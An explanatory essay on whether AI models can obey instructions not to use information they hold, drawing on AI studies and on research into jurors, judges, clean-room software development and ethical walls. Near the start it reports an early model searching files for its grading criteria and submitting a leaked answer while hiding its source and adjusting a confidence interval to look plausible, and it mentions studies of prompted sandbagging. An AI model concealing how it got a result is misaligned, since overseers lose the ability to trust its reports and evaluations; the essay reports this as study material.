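# Can AI systems reliably comply with instructions not to use knowledge they have?

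## What does it mean not to use something one knows?

An information-barrier instruction is an instruction not to use certain information that one has or could get. Judges give such instructions to jurors who have heard something they should not have. People now also give them to AI systems, mostly to large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Whether a model can comply is partly a question for experiments, but it helps to define compliance first, because "don't use it" can mean at least three different things, and a system can comply in one sense but not in another.

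The issue arises in software development, AI testing and privacy. Software developers sometimes want a clean-room rewrite, a new version of a program by people who never see the old code. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, describes trying for something close to that with Anthropic's model Claude, which had the old code in its training data, and Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, reports the dispute that followed. AI developers rely on held-out tests, whose questions or answers they keep from the system under test. Anthropic caught an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview searching a computer's files for anything about how its task would be scored, and it found the grading criteria. A privacy request can be as ordinary as a user letting an assistant read a folder of health records, then asking for an email to a colleague that doesn't draw on them.

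The remaining case, a leaked answer, also comes from the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's published account of how it tested the model. An early version of the model was told not to read the database records that held the answer to its task. While debugging something unrelated, it ran an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted that number without mentioning where it came from. It also widened the confidence interval around the number, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic judged the search itself to be an accident and has not seen this kind of cover-up in the final version.

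### Where the knowledge sits

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts text well. What the model learns, its trained-in knowledge, is spread across these weights, so nobody can simply find a fact and delete it. The context is the text available to the model while it works, including instructions, documents, search results and the model's own earlier output. Other information is in neither the weights nor the context, but in a file or web page that the model could open.

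Reach matters because many models now work as agents, taking many steps and using tools to read files, search and run code. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Each copy claimed a task by writing a small text file, changed the code, merged its changes with the other copies' work and then started another task. Every session began with no memory of earlier ones, so Carlini had the agents keep notes in files for later sessions. Whenever an agent opened a file, the file's contents entered its context.

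Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace, or chain of thought, becomes part of the context, and the answer depends on it.

### Not looking, not telling, not using

Non-access means not looking at the information. Carlini called the compiler a clean-room implementation because Claude had no internet access at any point. That is fair as a statement about access, but it leaves out what was already in Claude's weights. Lattner (2026), whose career has been largely in compilers, reviewed the result in *The Claude C Compiler*. The design choices Lattner picks out are textbook ones, and developers of LLVM, a widely used compiler toolkit, would recognise some of their names at once. Lattner also observes that the code of LLVM and of GCC, another standard compiler, was clearly in the training set. It is hard to say what not looking at trained-in knowledge would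 consist of, since there is no file to leave closed.

Non-disclosure means not stating the information. It is the easiest of the three to check, because a reader can search the output for the forbidden item. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word appeared in none of the stories. Yet a second model, given a word and two stories, picked the matching story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One model with the secret "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument and the bow on the shelf below it.

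Non-use is the demanding requirement, because it means producing the output one would have produced without the information. A system can fail to do this even if it neither looks the information up nor states it. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed this with simulated survey respondents. Market researchers sometimes have a model answer a questionnaire in the role of a described person, or persona. Lee and colleagues told personas that they had never heard of certain obscure but real items, such as psyllium husk, and asked them to rate each one from 1 to 7. The prompt gave no information about the item except its name. For comparison, the same personas rated invented counterparts with similar-looking names, such as "Psyllyer humb". The researchers had already excluded any invented item that any of the models claimed to recognise.

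When the researchers asked such a persona whether it knew the real item, it never claimed to, in 96 questions on each of two models. But across five models and 88 items with a good reputation, the personas rated the real item 0.32 points above its twin on average (95% interval 0.24 to 0.41), and the gap was positive for every model. Some of that gap could come from the names, which were imperfectly matched. A person who had never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb. The results for household chemicals with a documented hazard are harder to explain by the names. The personas rated these 0.57 points below their twins, which is the direction one would expect if knowledge of the chemicals affected the ratings, and the opposite of what familiarity alone would produce.

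Some models can avoid using information they have. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models playing characters with limited perception, such as a character who hears a sentence in a language they do not understand. The model's context contained both the sentence and a statement of the character's limits. Most of the open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) correctly identified what the character could perceive but still used the off-limits content in most replies. Most proprietary models avoided that content while still using what the character was allowed to know.

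### A definition by comparison

The phrase "would have produced without it" can be made exact. Call the knowledge K and the instruction I. Non-use holds when, for every task and every possible output,

P(output | task, K, I) = P(output | task, without K)

The left side describes the system that has K and has received the instruction not to use it, and the right side describes the same system if it had never had K. Any difference between the two sides counts as leakage, which is any effect of the forbidden information on the output, even if the output doesn't state that information.

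Computer security has used a condition of this kind for decades under the name non-interference, usually traced to a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) gives a version for machine learning. If two collections of data are identical in everything that a group of users is allowed to see, then any query from those users must have the same probability of producing any given set of outputs under both. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) reach a very similar condition in their work on privacy, *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*. They treat a model as assigning probabilities to responses, and conclude that a real defence would need to keep those probabilities roughly the same whatever the secret is.

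True ignorance means that a system never had the information. Simulated ignorance means that it has the information but has been told to act as if it doesn't. Both terms come from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models could forecast past events as if they didn't know the outcomes. It found traces of the outcomes in the forecasts even where the written reasoning did not appear to use them. In these terms, an information-barrier instruction works if the results of simulated ignorance can't be distinguished from those of true ignorance.

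This is a claim about probabilities, and a single output cannot settle it. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt yields different answers on different runs. A story set in a lighthouse proves little about whether the writer had "lighthouse" as a secret, because writers without that secret set stories in lighthouses too. Testing the claim means measuring how much more or less often writers with the secret do so.

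Suppose a test has four options per question and the answers are arbitrary, like which of four codes opens a lock, so reasoning doesn't help. A system that hasn't seen the answers gets 25% right by guessing. Two other systems have seen the answers and have been told to ignore them.

| System | Right option | Each wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the answers | 25% | 25% |
| Has them, drifts toward them | 40% | 20% |
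| Has them, steers away from them | 10% | 30% |

The system that scores 40% is obviously leaking knowledge, and the one that scores 10% is leaking just as much. It could not avoid the right option that reliably without knowing which one it is, and an observer who bets against its choices will do better than chance. By one standard measure, the largest difference in the probability of any set of outcomes, both systems are 15 percentage points away from the 25% expected from ignorance.

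Detecting this requires a fairly large number of questions. On a test of 20, the 40% system would typically get eight right, but pure guessing gets eight or more right about one time in ten. Guessing gets two or fewer right about as often. On a test of 100, guessing gets 40 or more right less than once in a thousand times, and ten or fewer even less often.

Examiners have long relied on below-chance scores when testing people. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed the suspect two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. The suspect picked the wrong set every time, over more than ten trials. Someone who could not tell which set was worth more would get ten wrong in a row about 0.1% of the time.

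Models also overcorrect. When Holtzman and West told the writing models to avoid any theme or image connected with the secret, the guessing model's accuracy fell far below 50% for most of them, to 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and under 9% for GPT-5.4. Reversing its guesses recovered most of the signal. A model hiding "patience" wrote about a man smashing plates and driving at over ninety. Given the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set ten or eleven of its fifteen stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret was, but the story whose secret was "lighthouse" took place in a hospital waiting room. Fairoze and colleagues similarly found that models told to protect a number tended to leave it out when producing other numbers, and its absence helped to identify it. Holtzman and West's stronger instruction did make it almost impossible for a reader to name the secret word outright, with 2 successes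 in 210 attempts against 45 before.

A test-taker who scores exactly 25% may still have used the answers. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that a substantial share of people who feign a deficit deliberately answer at random, and the usual test misses them. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models that had been asked to do badly on a multiple-choice test did not score below chance either. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), one of them, Llama-3-8B, put well over half its answers on options E and F, a pattern that did not look like ignorance even though its score alone would have.

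Oddly, a system that knows every answer but picks its options with a fair die satisfies the definition perfectly on the lock-code test, because the definition covers only the system's output. For most purposes that seems right, since the person who gives the instruction usually wants a result that the knowledge hasn't influenced and doesn't particularly care what happened inside the system.

### The missing ignorant system

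Applying the definition requires a system that lacks K for comparison. If K is in the context or in a file, an experimenter can easily remove it and run the model again. If K is in the weights, the experimenter would have to train a second model from scratch on everything except K, which is too expensive to do for a large commercial model.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected passages that a relatively small model could finish word for word when given the first half. They removed every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again from the beginning. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages, because near-copies or shorter fragments had survived in the data, or because the passage followed a pattern that any competent model could continue. A stricter filter,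 which also removed partial matches, reduced the figure to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the experiment on a different model, which could also still complete a significant fraction of the removed passages.

A model retrained "without" the passage could be one that never saw an exact copy, or one that never saw a near-copy either. The filter could also remove whatever allowed the model to work the passage out, but it would then start to remove ordinary competence. For example, a Claude that had never seen the code of GCC or LLVM, or any textbook or forum post that discusses them, would lack more than one piece of information and might not be able to write a compiler. The lock-code test avoided this problem only because its answers were unrelated to anything else. A model that has seen the answer key to a chemistry exam also knows some chemistry, so the score it would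 have got without the key isn't 25% or any other number that can be looked up.

Experimenters therefore use stand-ins. Li and colleagues compared questions settled before the models' knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which the training data holds little or nothing, with questions settled afterwards. Lee and colleagues kept the same model and replaced the item with an invented twin. Stand-ins rely on the assumption that nothing else changed along with K, and Lee and colleagues saw signs that theirs did not fully meet it. Even without a persona, twins modelled on well-regarded items scored 0.79 points higher than twins modelled on badly regarded ones, probably because the made-up names still hinted at the originals.

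## How well do people disregard what they have been told to ignore?

Judges were telling jurors to disregard evidence long before anyone gave language models similar instructions, and researchers have tested these instructions on mock jurors since the 1950s. The experiments can compare jurors told to ignore a piece of evidence with jurors who never heard it, because researchers can recruit more people and leave the evidence out of their trial. Tests of language models often lack a comparable model that never had the knowledge.

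*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes a particularly clean experiment by the psychologists Kassin and Sommers (1997). College students read a summary of a double murder case with weak evidence against the defendant. Most also read about a wiretapped phone call in which the defendant said incriminating things to a friend. The judge's response to the call varied.

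| What the students read about the call | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge admitted it as evidence | 79% |
| The judge excluded it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge excluded it because the recording was inaudible | 24% |

The instruction removed a little under half of the call's effect when the problem was the missing warrant, and all of it when the problem was the sound quality. The second result doesn't show perfect compliance, because students who believed the judge that the recording was unintelligible had very little left to ignore. Students who read about the missing warrant still had good reason to think the defendant was guilty.

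Information may still influence people after they are told it is false. In a 1994 experiment by Golding and Hauselt, which Wistrich and colleagues also describe, an accomplice of the researchers told some students something unpleasant about a teaching assistant. Students later rated how nice the assistant was, from 1 to 10. The average was 9.33 among those who had heard nothing bad and 6.58 among those who had heard the story. When the accomplice added that the students shouldn't have been told, the average was almost the same, at 6.71. When the accomplice instead said that the story was about someone else, the average rose to 8.09, still more than a point below 9.33.

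A 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues pooled over 40 studies of instructions to disregard evidence. Temple Law's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, an article for trial lawyers adapted from a court brief, quotes its main conclusions. When the forbidden evidence had made a real impression on jurors, the instruction did not fully remove its effect. The remaining effect was small but "quite robust", and it appeared whether the evidence favoured the prosecution or the defence. When the evidence was against the defendant, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason for them or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

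Explaining why evidence should be ignored can help, but it doesn't always. Pickel (1995) found that mock jurors were worse at ignoring a prior conviction when the judge explained the legal rule than when the judge simply told them to ignore it. Instructions can also backfire. In an experiment reported by Broeder in 1959, thirty mock juries heard a recorded trial about a car crash. They awarded the injured passenger an average of $33,000 if they learned that the driver had no insurance, and $37,000 if they learned that he was insured. When the judge told juries to disregard the driver's insurance, the average rose to $46,000. Broeder attributed the higher award to the fuss made over the insurance. Wistrich and colleagues list later experiments with almost every possible result, including some in which jurors overcorrected, treating the side that had objected to the evidence better than they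 would have if they had never heard it.

### Judges

Judges might do better than jurors, since they know what the rules are for and apply them regularly. American courts generally presume that judges can put inadmissible evidence aside. Wistrich and colleagues tested this on 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. The judges read short case descriptions and ruled on each. Some versions of a case included information the judge was supposed to disregard, and others left it out.

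| Information to disregard | Judges without it | Judges with it |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's offer to settle for $175,000 | $1,396,000 average award | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's offer to settle for $10 million | $808,000 average award | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's confidential talk with a lawyer | 55.6% ruled for the plaintiff | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the complainant in an assault case | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% |
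| Plaintiff's old convictions for fraud | $778,000 average award | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | 78-month average sentence | 85.9 months |
| What a police search turned up | 23.9% found the search justified | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused a request for a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% |

Except in the settlement and search cases, the judges who had the information first ruled on whether they could use it, and the right-hand column includes only those who ruled that they could not. In the lawyer case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised a producer credit, but admitted on a tape of a confidential conversation to never having asked for one. Of the judges who ruled that the tape was privileged and so could not be used, 29% found for the consultant, compared with 25% of those who admitted it. Excluding the tape seems to have made very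 little difference to how judges decided the case.

Some of these effects are less certain than others. The two settlement offers changed the average award a lot, but a few very large awards can do that, and the medians changed less, from $600,000 to $500,000 and from $700,000 to $1 million. The effect of the fraud convictions was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sentencing result comes from only 25 judges, but the difference between the groups was large. All 12 judges who didn't have the forbidden facts gave the shortest sentence in the guidelines, while only 6 of the 13 who had them did. Wistrich and colleagues left out one other judge who didn't have the facts and gave a sentence below the guidelines.

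In the last two cases the judges did disregard the information, or came close. In the search case, a police officer thought a parked car smelled of burnt methamphetamine. Some judges decided whether to grant a warrant to search the trunk. Others learned that the officer had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun from a murder earlier that evening, and decided whether the officer had had good enough grounds beforehand. The two groups answered almost identically. In the confession case, the defendant correctly described dropping a ski mask and a gun outside the shop, a detail the police had not mentioned. This makes the defendant's guilt hard to doubt, but the judges who excluded the confession convicted about as rarely as those who never saw it.

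However, each group had only about 50 judges. In the search case, the researchers had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points but only about a 20% chance of detecting one of 10 points, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Wistrich and colleagues aren't sure why these two cases came out differently. Both involved constitutional rights, but the researchers doubt that judges take the confidentiality of legal advice any less seriously. They note that higher courts are more likely to review and overturn these two decisions than the others. Judges may also have a rule of thumb for officers who say they smelled drugs, which would leave less room for the outcome of the search to influence them. In the other case, judges may have noticed that the confession was affecting them and demanded stronger proof to compensate. A judge who compensated by exactly the right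 amount would meet the definition of non-use, even though the confession had changed how the judge saw the case.

### How the information gets in

One explanation is that jurors assemble the evidence into a story and interpret each new item in light of it, as the psychologists Hastie and Pennington proposed. Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, calls this the orthodox view among psychologists who study juries. If this view is right, a juror who wants to disregard one item has to undo its effect on how they interpreted the rest.

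The psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues showed something similar in 1975. They asked students to pick out the genuine suicide notes from a set of ten, and told some that they had done very well and others that they had done badly. Then they revealed that every note was fake. The students who had heard that they did well still expected to do well on a real version of the task, and the others still expected to do badly. According to Wistrich and colleagues, this was largely because the students had come up with explanations for their scores, which they kept believing after learning that the scores were meaningless. One student had attributed a good score to enjoying the poetry of Sylvia Plath, who killed herself.

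Hindsight bias is the tendency to see past events as more predictable than they were. Fischhoff published the classic study in 1975. As *Intentionally Biased* (Dietvorst and Simonsohn, 2019) describes it, participants received a multiple-choice question and its correct answer, then estimated how many other people would choose that answer. Their estimates were too high. The judges in the search case faced a similar task, which is partly why their result surprised Wistrich and colleagues. In other studies, judges had shown hindsight bias about negligence and the outcomes of appeals.

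The curse of knowledge is the difficulty informed people have in predicting what less informed people think. Camerer and colleagues (1989) told students what various companies had earned. The students then made judgments that depended on estimating what people without those figures had expected the companies to earn. Knowing the figures biased the students' estimates.

Wegner and colleagues (1987) studied thought suppression, or trying not to think of something, by asking students not to think of a white bear and to report whenever they did. The students thought of it more than once a minute. In a later session, when they no longer had to avoid the bear, they reported it more often than they would have if they had never tried to suppress it. Wegner's explanation is that people have to keep a thought available to check whether they are avoiding it.

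This kind of result may be the least relevant of the four, though people often bring it up when they discuss juries. Sklansky points out that judges ask jurors to disregard evidence, not to forget it. A juror could keep thinking about a confession and still reach a verdict without relying on it.

### Cannot or will not

These explanations mostly assume that people try to ignore the information and fail. Dietvorst and Simonsohn argue that people often aren't trying, because they think the information is useful. The difference matters to anyone who writes such an instruction for people or models, because persuasion might work when someone is unwilling, rather than unable, to comply.

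Their first two studies repeated the designs of Fischhoff and of Camerer and colleagues, and also asked participants whether using the information would make their estimates more accurate. About 70% thought it would. The original researchers regarded the information as something to ignore, but most participants apparently did not.

Dietvorst and Simonsohn tried to separate the two explanations directly. Participants had to predict how another person would answer a multiple-choice question. They were first asked whether they would use the correct answer to make this prediction if they had it. The researchers then gave the correct answer to randomly chosen participants. Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias. If people were unable to ignore an answer, it should also have affected those who had said they would not use it.

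This is good evidence that some people can ignore an answer, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because the participants decided for themselves whether they were willing to ignore it. Those who said they would not use the answer may also have been better at ignoring it, or may have felt bound by what they had said.

The last study avoids this problem by trying to change what people want. It gave 571 participants the murder case from Kassin and Sommers, in which the defendant confesses in a phone call. As in the original, more people voted guilty when the judge excluded the call for lack of a warrant than when the judge excluded it as unreliable. A statistical analysis linked this difference to how much people wanted to use the call. When the judge also explained what would follow if courts allowed searches without warrants, guilty votes fell. The explanation didn't make the call any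 less informative, so at least some of these jurors had been able to ignore it all along.

Wistrich and colleagues considered the same possibility for their judges. They call it plausible but find it less convincing than the view that the judges could not help being influenced. They argue that earlier psychological research supports this second view, that judges generally try to follow the rules, as they believe, and that their own results fit it better. On the last point, they note that a judge might acquit in the assault case out of a sense of justice, but it is hard to see how a sense of justice would lead judges to award less after a low settlement offer and more after a high one. This example is less decisive than it seems, because they also say that a settlement offer is arguably relevant, since it reflects how badly the plaintiff feels harmed. A judge who thought so could have used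 it on purpose.

The suicide notes and the teaching assistant are harder for Dietvorst and Simonsohn to explain, because nobody has a reason to rely on a score they know is invented, or to blame someone for what another person did (although some students may not have believed the correction). Both accounts are probably right about different cases. People sometimes keep using good information because it is good, and sometimes they don't notice that they still hold conclusions they drew from bad information.

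People may also partly comply, keeping the belief but not acting on it. Sklansky cites a 1994 experiment by Kerwin and Shaffer in which an instruction to disregard evidence changed the verdicts of deliberating jurors but not their beliefs about the case.

### Can jurors get help?

Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four ways of making an instruction to disregard evidence more effective. The case was a fatal shooting in a bar fight, and the inadmissible evidence was the defendant's old conviction. The judge could explain why the conviction was a poor guide to guilt, or the defence lawyer could question the prosecution's motive for bringing it up. Before the trial, jurors could promise to disregard inadmissible evidence, or could advise future jurors on how to do so.

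In their first study, 322 people each received one of the 16 combinations of the four methods, along with the judge's instruction. No method had a significant effect alone, and the only significant result was the interaction of all four. The researchers estimated that 60% of jurors would vote not guilty with all four methods, compared with 48% with none. But they tested 15 effects without correcting for the number of tests, so even if none of the methods had any effect, at least one result would more likely than not be significant.

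They then tried the full package on 624 new participants.

| What the mock jurors received | Voted guilty |
|---|---|
| No inadmissible evidence | 43.5% |
| The evidence, with no objection | 44.7% |
| The evidence and an instruction to disregard it | 46.5% |
| The evidence, the instruction and all four methods | 37.2% |

The groups did not differ significantly overall. The package beat the plain instruction only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). A more basic problem is that the old conviction barely changed the verdicts, so there was almost no effect to remove. If the drop to 37.2% is real, it takes the rate below that of people who never heard the evidence. One possible reason is that the defence lawyer, while questioning the prosecution's motive, also suggested that its case was weak, which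 is a reason to acquit whether or not the juror ignored the conviction. Sandberg and colleagues say their results show early promise but the methods aren't ready for courts to adopt.

### The case for the instructions

Sklansky thinks that instructions to disregard evidence work better than their reputation suggests. Lawyers like to quote Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court, who called the belief that such instructions cure prejudice "unmitigated fiction". Sklansky collected 33 published studies on mock jurors and found that the instructions sometimes worked, sometimes had no effect and sometimes backfired. Later researchers rarely reproduced a specific finding.

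Later articles also misreport some of the successes. In a 1973 study at the London School of Economics, mock jurors were more likely to convict if they learned of the defendant's prior conviction for a similar offence, and an instruction to disregard it eliminated the effect. Later authors have written that the instruction worked in only one of the study's two cases, that it helped slightly, or that it did nothing.

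Sklansky also argues that many studies are biased toward finding that instructions to disregard evidence fail. Most don't let the jurors deliberate, though jurors who do deliberate tend to follow the instruction better, and remind each other of it when someone brings up forbidden evidence. Some use instructions that make little sense. One told jurors to use a defendant's record only to help decide who had committed the robbery, which was almost all they had to decide. Others treat the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that the instruction did nothing, when the study may have been too small to detect an effect.

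Sklansky also doesn't think that building a story from the evidence prevents jurors from disregarding some of it. Jurors already decide what their story has to explain, leaving out things like the courtroom furniture and last night's dreams, and they revise the story throughout the trial as new evidence comes in. Dropping an item they have been told to ignore may be difficult, but it isn't obviously a different kind of task.

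Sklansky's most important objection is that some studies compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither. Sklansky likens this to testing a drug by comparing patients who took it with people who were never ill, which shows whether the drug is a complete cure but not whether it helps. To test whether the instruction helps, a study needs jurors who heard the evidence and got no instruction.

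In Kassin and Sommers's study, 79% of jurors voted guilty when they were allowed to use the call, 55% when they were told to ignore it for lack of a warrant, and 24% when they never heard about it. The instruction helped a lot, but it left guilty votes far above the level among jurors who never heard about the call. Sklansky thinks that help is often enough for a court, because trials are imperfect anyway and many rules of evidence can still serve their purpose if some excluded evidence influences jurors. For example, a rule that protects conversations with lawyers can encourage people to talk to their lawyers even if jurors don't always fully disregard those conversations. But non-use is a stricter requirement, and the right comparison for it is with people who never had the information.

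Wistrich and colleagues suspect that judges can't reliably tell which evidence they are able to ignore. They recommend that a judge who has supervised settlement talks should not decide the same case, which would keep the judge who sets the award from learning about the settlement offers.

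## How do professions keep information out of a decision?

If a judge has heard the settlement offers in a case, the case can be given to another judge who hasn't. The new judge doesn't know the offers, whereas the first judge, if told to ignore them, would have to act as if they didn't know them. Software companies, law firms, banks and prosecutors similarly try to keep information away from the people doing the work, and they record who has seen what. Sometimes the law also makes the side that had the information prove that it made no difference.

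### The clean room

Programmers who want to match a competitor's program can learn a lot by reading its code, but they may then copy it, deliberately or not, which can infringe copyright. Clean-room development splits the work so that nobody who reads the competitor's code writes the new code.

IPWatchdog's *Preventing an IP Infection* (2023) describes the clean-room procedure. One team, in the "dirty room", has access to the old program and writes a specification of what the new one has to do, leaving out anything the competitor owns. A monitor checks the specification for protected material, marks any problems, and has the team revise it until the monitor finds none. The monitor then passes it to the clean-room team, who have never seen the old code and write the new program from the specification.

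For example, the specification could require the program to open a certain type of file and sort its records by date, but it could not include the old program's sorting code.

If the procedure works, everything the clean-room team learns about the old program is in one document, which the company can later show to a court. The weak point is the monitor's judgment about which details the new program needs and which only reflect how the original programmers wrote the old one. If a protected detail gets through, the clean-room team will use it without knowing it is protected.

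The company also has to choose the right people. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Use of Clean Rooms* has separate sections on screening employees who may have seen the protected material and on safeguards for people who had access but still have some role in the project. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, doubts that anyone can completely rule out earlier exposure when the old code is public. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* that a coding agent with the old program in its workspace has no separation from it at all.

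### Two clean rooms in court

In the 1980s the chipmaker Intel accused its Japanese rival NEC of copying microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor. The engineer who wrote NEC's microcode had studied Intel's, so NEC could not claim ignorance. Instead, as Tech Monitor reported during the trial, it offered an experiment in which another engineer received the relevant hardware, but neither company's microcode, and wrote a new version. NEC said the result was very similar to Intel's code, which would mean the hardware and the task explained much of the resemblance, but Intel saw significant differences.

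Judge William Gray ruled in 1989 that copyright covers microcode but that NEC had not infringed Intel's copyright, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. The trade site Smarter MSP says the court treated the clean-room code as "persuasive evidence" for NEC. NEC had another defence, since Gray also found that Intel had forfeited its copyrights by letting chips go out without a copyright notice, Tech Monitor reported.

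NEC's clean room therefore supplied a comparable author who never had the information, rather than keeping it from the person who wrote the disputed code. But one engineer is a very small sample, and the experiment could show only that someone could write similar code without seeing Intel's, not what NEC's own engineer had relied on.

Altai, a software company, built its barrier after one of its programmers had copied another company's code. *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (Walker, 1992), the appeals court's first opinion in the case, describes the copying. Claude Arney left Computer Associates for Altai in 1984 and took the source code of ADAPTER, a component that let a program run on different operating systems. He then wrote a similar component for Altai, called OSCAR, and copied about 30% of its code from ADAPTER without anyone else at Altai knowing.

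Computer Associates sued in 1988. Altai's president, James Williams, learned from Arney which sections had been copied, without looking at ADAPTER himself. Altai locked away Arney's copy of ADAPTER, kept him off the project and gave the rewrite to eight programmers who had not worked on the first version. Williams gave them a description of the operating system services involved, and they finished in about six months.

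This was looser than the textbook procedure, because Altai wanted to keep as much of the old OSCAR as it legitimately could. The courts didn't rely on the barrier anyway. The trial judge assumed Altai had access to ADAPTER during the rewrite and asked only whether the two programs were too similar.

The appeals court approved a way of answering that question in three steps. A court first breaks the older program down into levels, from individual lines of code up to its overall purpose. At each level it removes whatever copyright doesn't protect, which includes:

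- ideas, and any design that efficiency more or less dictates
- features that outside conditions require, such as the hardware or the need to work with other programs
- material in the public domain

It then compares whatever is left with the newer program. The judges reasoned that a task may have only a few efficient solutions, so programmers working independently may well choose the same one. Such similarity is about as consistent with independent work as with copying. In effect, the court was estimating what programmers who had never seen ADAPTER would have written.

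Almost no lines of code in the two programs were identical. Both programs requested similar services because the operating system and the programs they connected to required them, and their overall organisation was similar but obvious. A few lists and macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations) resembled protected parts of ADAPTER, but not enough to make the rewrite infringing. Altai still owed $364,444 for the first version.

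Copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself, which trade secret law can protect. In an amended opinion, which Open Casebook reproduces, the appeals court sent the trade secret claim back to the trial court. The judges thought the rewritten program might still contain secrets Arney had brought to Altai, even though it contained none of ADAPTER's protected expression. Arney had persuaded Williams to add a separate compatibility component without saying that the idea came from ADAPTER, and the eight new programmers who replaced the copied code were still writing that component.

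### Walls inside a firm

A law firm has a similar problem when it hires a lawyer who used to work for the other side. Lawyers owe former clients confidentiality, and under the usual rule one lawyer's conflict of interest disqualifies the whole firm. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states can adopt or change, let the firm continue if it puts the new lawyer behind an ethical wall.

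Rule 1.0(k) defines screening as isolating a lawyer from any participation in a matter, through timely procedures that are reasonably adequate to protect the information. In practice, the firm blocks the lawyer's access to the files and tells colleagues not to discuss the case with them. Rule 1.10 adds that the lawyer may not receive any part of the fee from the case. The firm must promptly notify the former client in writing and describe the screening procedures. The lawyer and a partner must also certify that they have complied, at reasonable intervals if the client asks and again when the screening ends.

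Timing matters because a wall can't undo a conversation that has already happened. The ban on sharing the fee removes one motive for helping. The certificates are a weaker safeguard because the former client mostly relies on the word of the people it has reason to worry about. Some states don't let firms use these walls without the former client's consent.

Banks use similar barriers, traditionally called Chinese walls, between staff who advise competing companies. In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* turned the practice into rules for a computer system. The system groups files by company and companies by industry. Once people have read one company's files, they can't read those of its competitors.

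Brewer and Nash's example has three companies: Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B. Suppose a new analyst asks for their files in this order:

| Request | Already read | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company-A | Nothing | Allowed |
| Bank-A | Oil Company-A | Allowed, since they don't compete |
| Oil Company-B | Oil Company-A and Bank-A | Refused, since it competes with Oil Company-A |

If the analyst had started with Oil Company-B, the system would have refused Oil Company-A instead. No file is more secret than another, so permission depends only on what the person has already read. The system therefore needs a complete record of what each person has read. Brewer and Nash represent this record as a table with a row for each person and a column for each file. Two analysts can cover all three companies unless both start with the same oil company, in which case the bank needs a third.

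Even when access to files is restricted, information can spread through what people write. Suppose this analyst copies a fact about Oil Company-A into Bank-A's files. A colleague who handles Bank-A and Oil Company-B can then read it without opening Oil Company-A's files. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that nobody may write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential data. The rule is so strict that an analyst with access to both Oil Company-A and Bank-A can't write to either company's files. It exempts data disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from, and everyone may read such data. Brewer and Nash assume that the disguise works, and leave to others the problem of working out the company from the disguised data.

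The system also records only what people have read through it, and assumes that new users know nothing. That assumption would be wrong for an analyst who used to work at Oil Company-B, and even more so for a language model. The record would also miss conversations between colleagues, so it is hard to tell how well such walls work.

### Proving an independent source

Sometimes the information has already been disclosed when the work begins. Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, people can refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them. The government can compel them to testify anyway if it promises not to use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against them. It can still prosecute them with other evidence.

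In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that nobody could trace all the subtle ways a prosecutor might benefit from testimony compelled under a promise not to use it against them. It might, for example, suggest a lead or the name of another witness. The majority placed the burden of proof on the government. Once defendants show that they testified under such a promise, prosecutors must prove that their evidence comes from a source "wholly independent of the compelled testimony". The aim is to leave both sides in substantially the same position as if the witness had stayed silent. This is close to the definition of non-use, except that the court looks at where the evidence came from instead of comparing outcomes.

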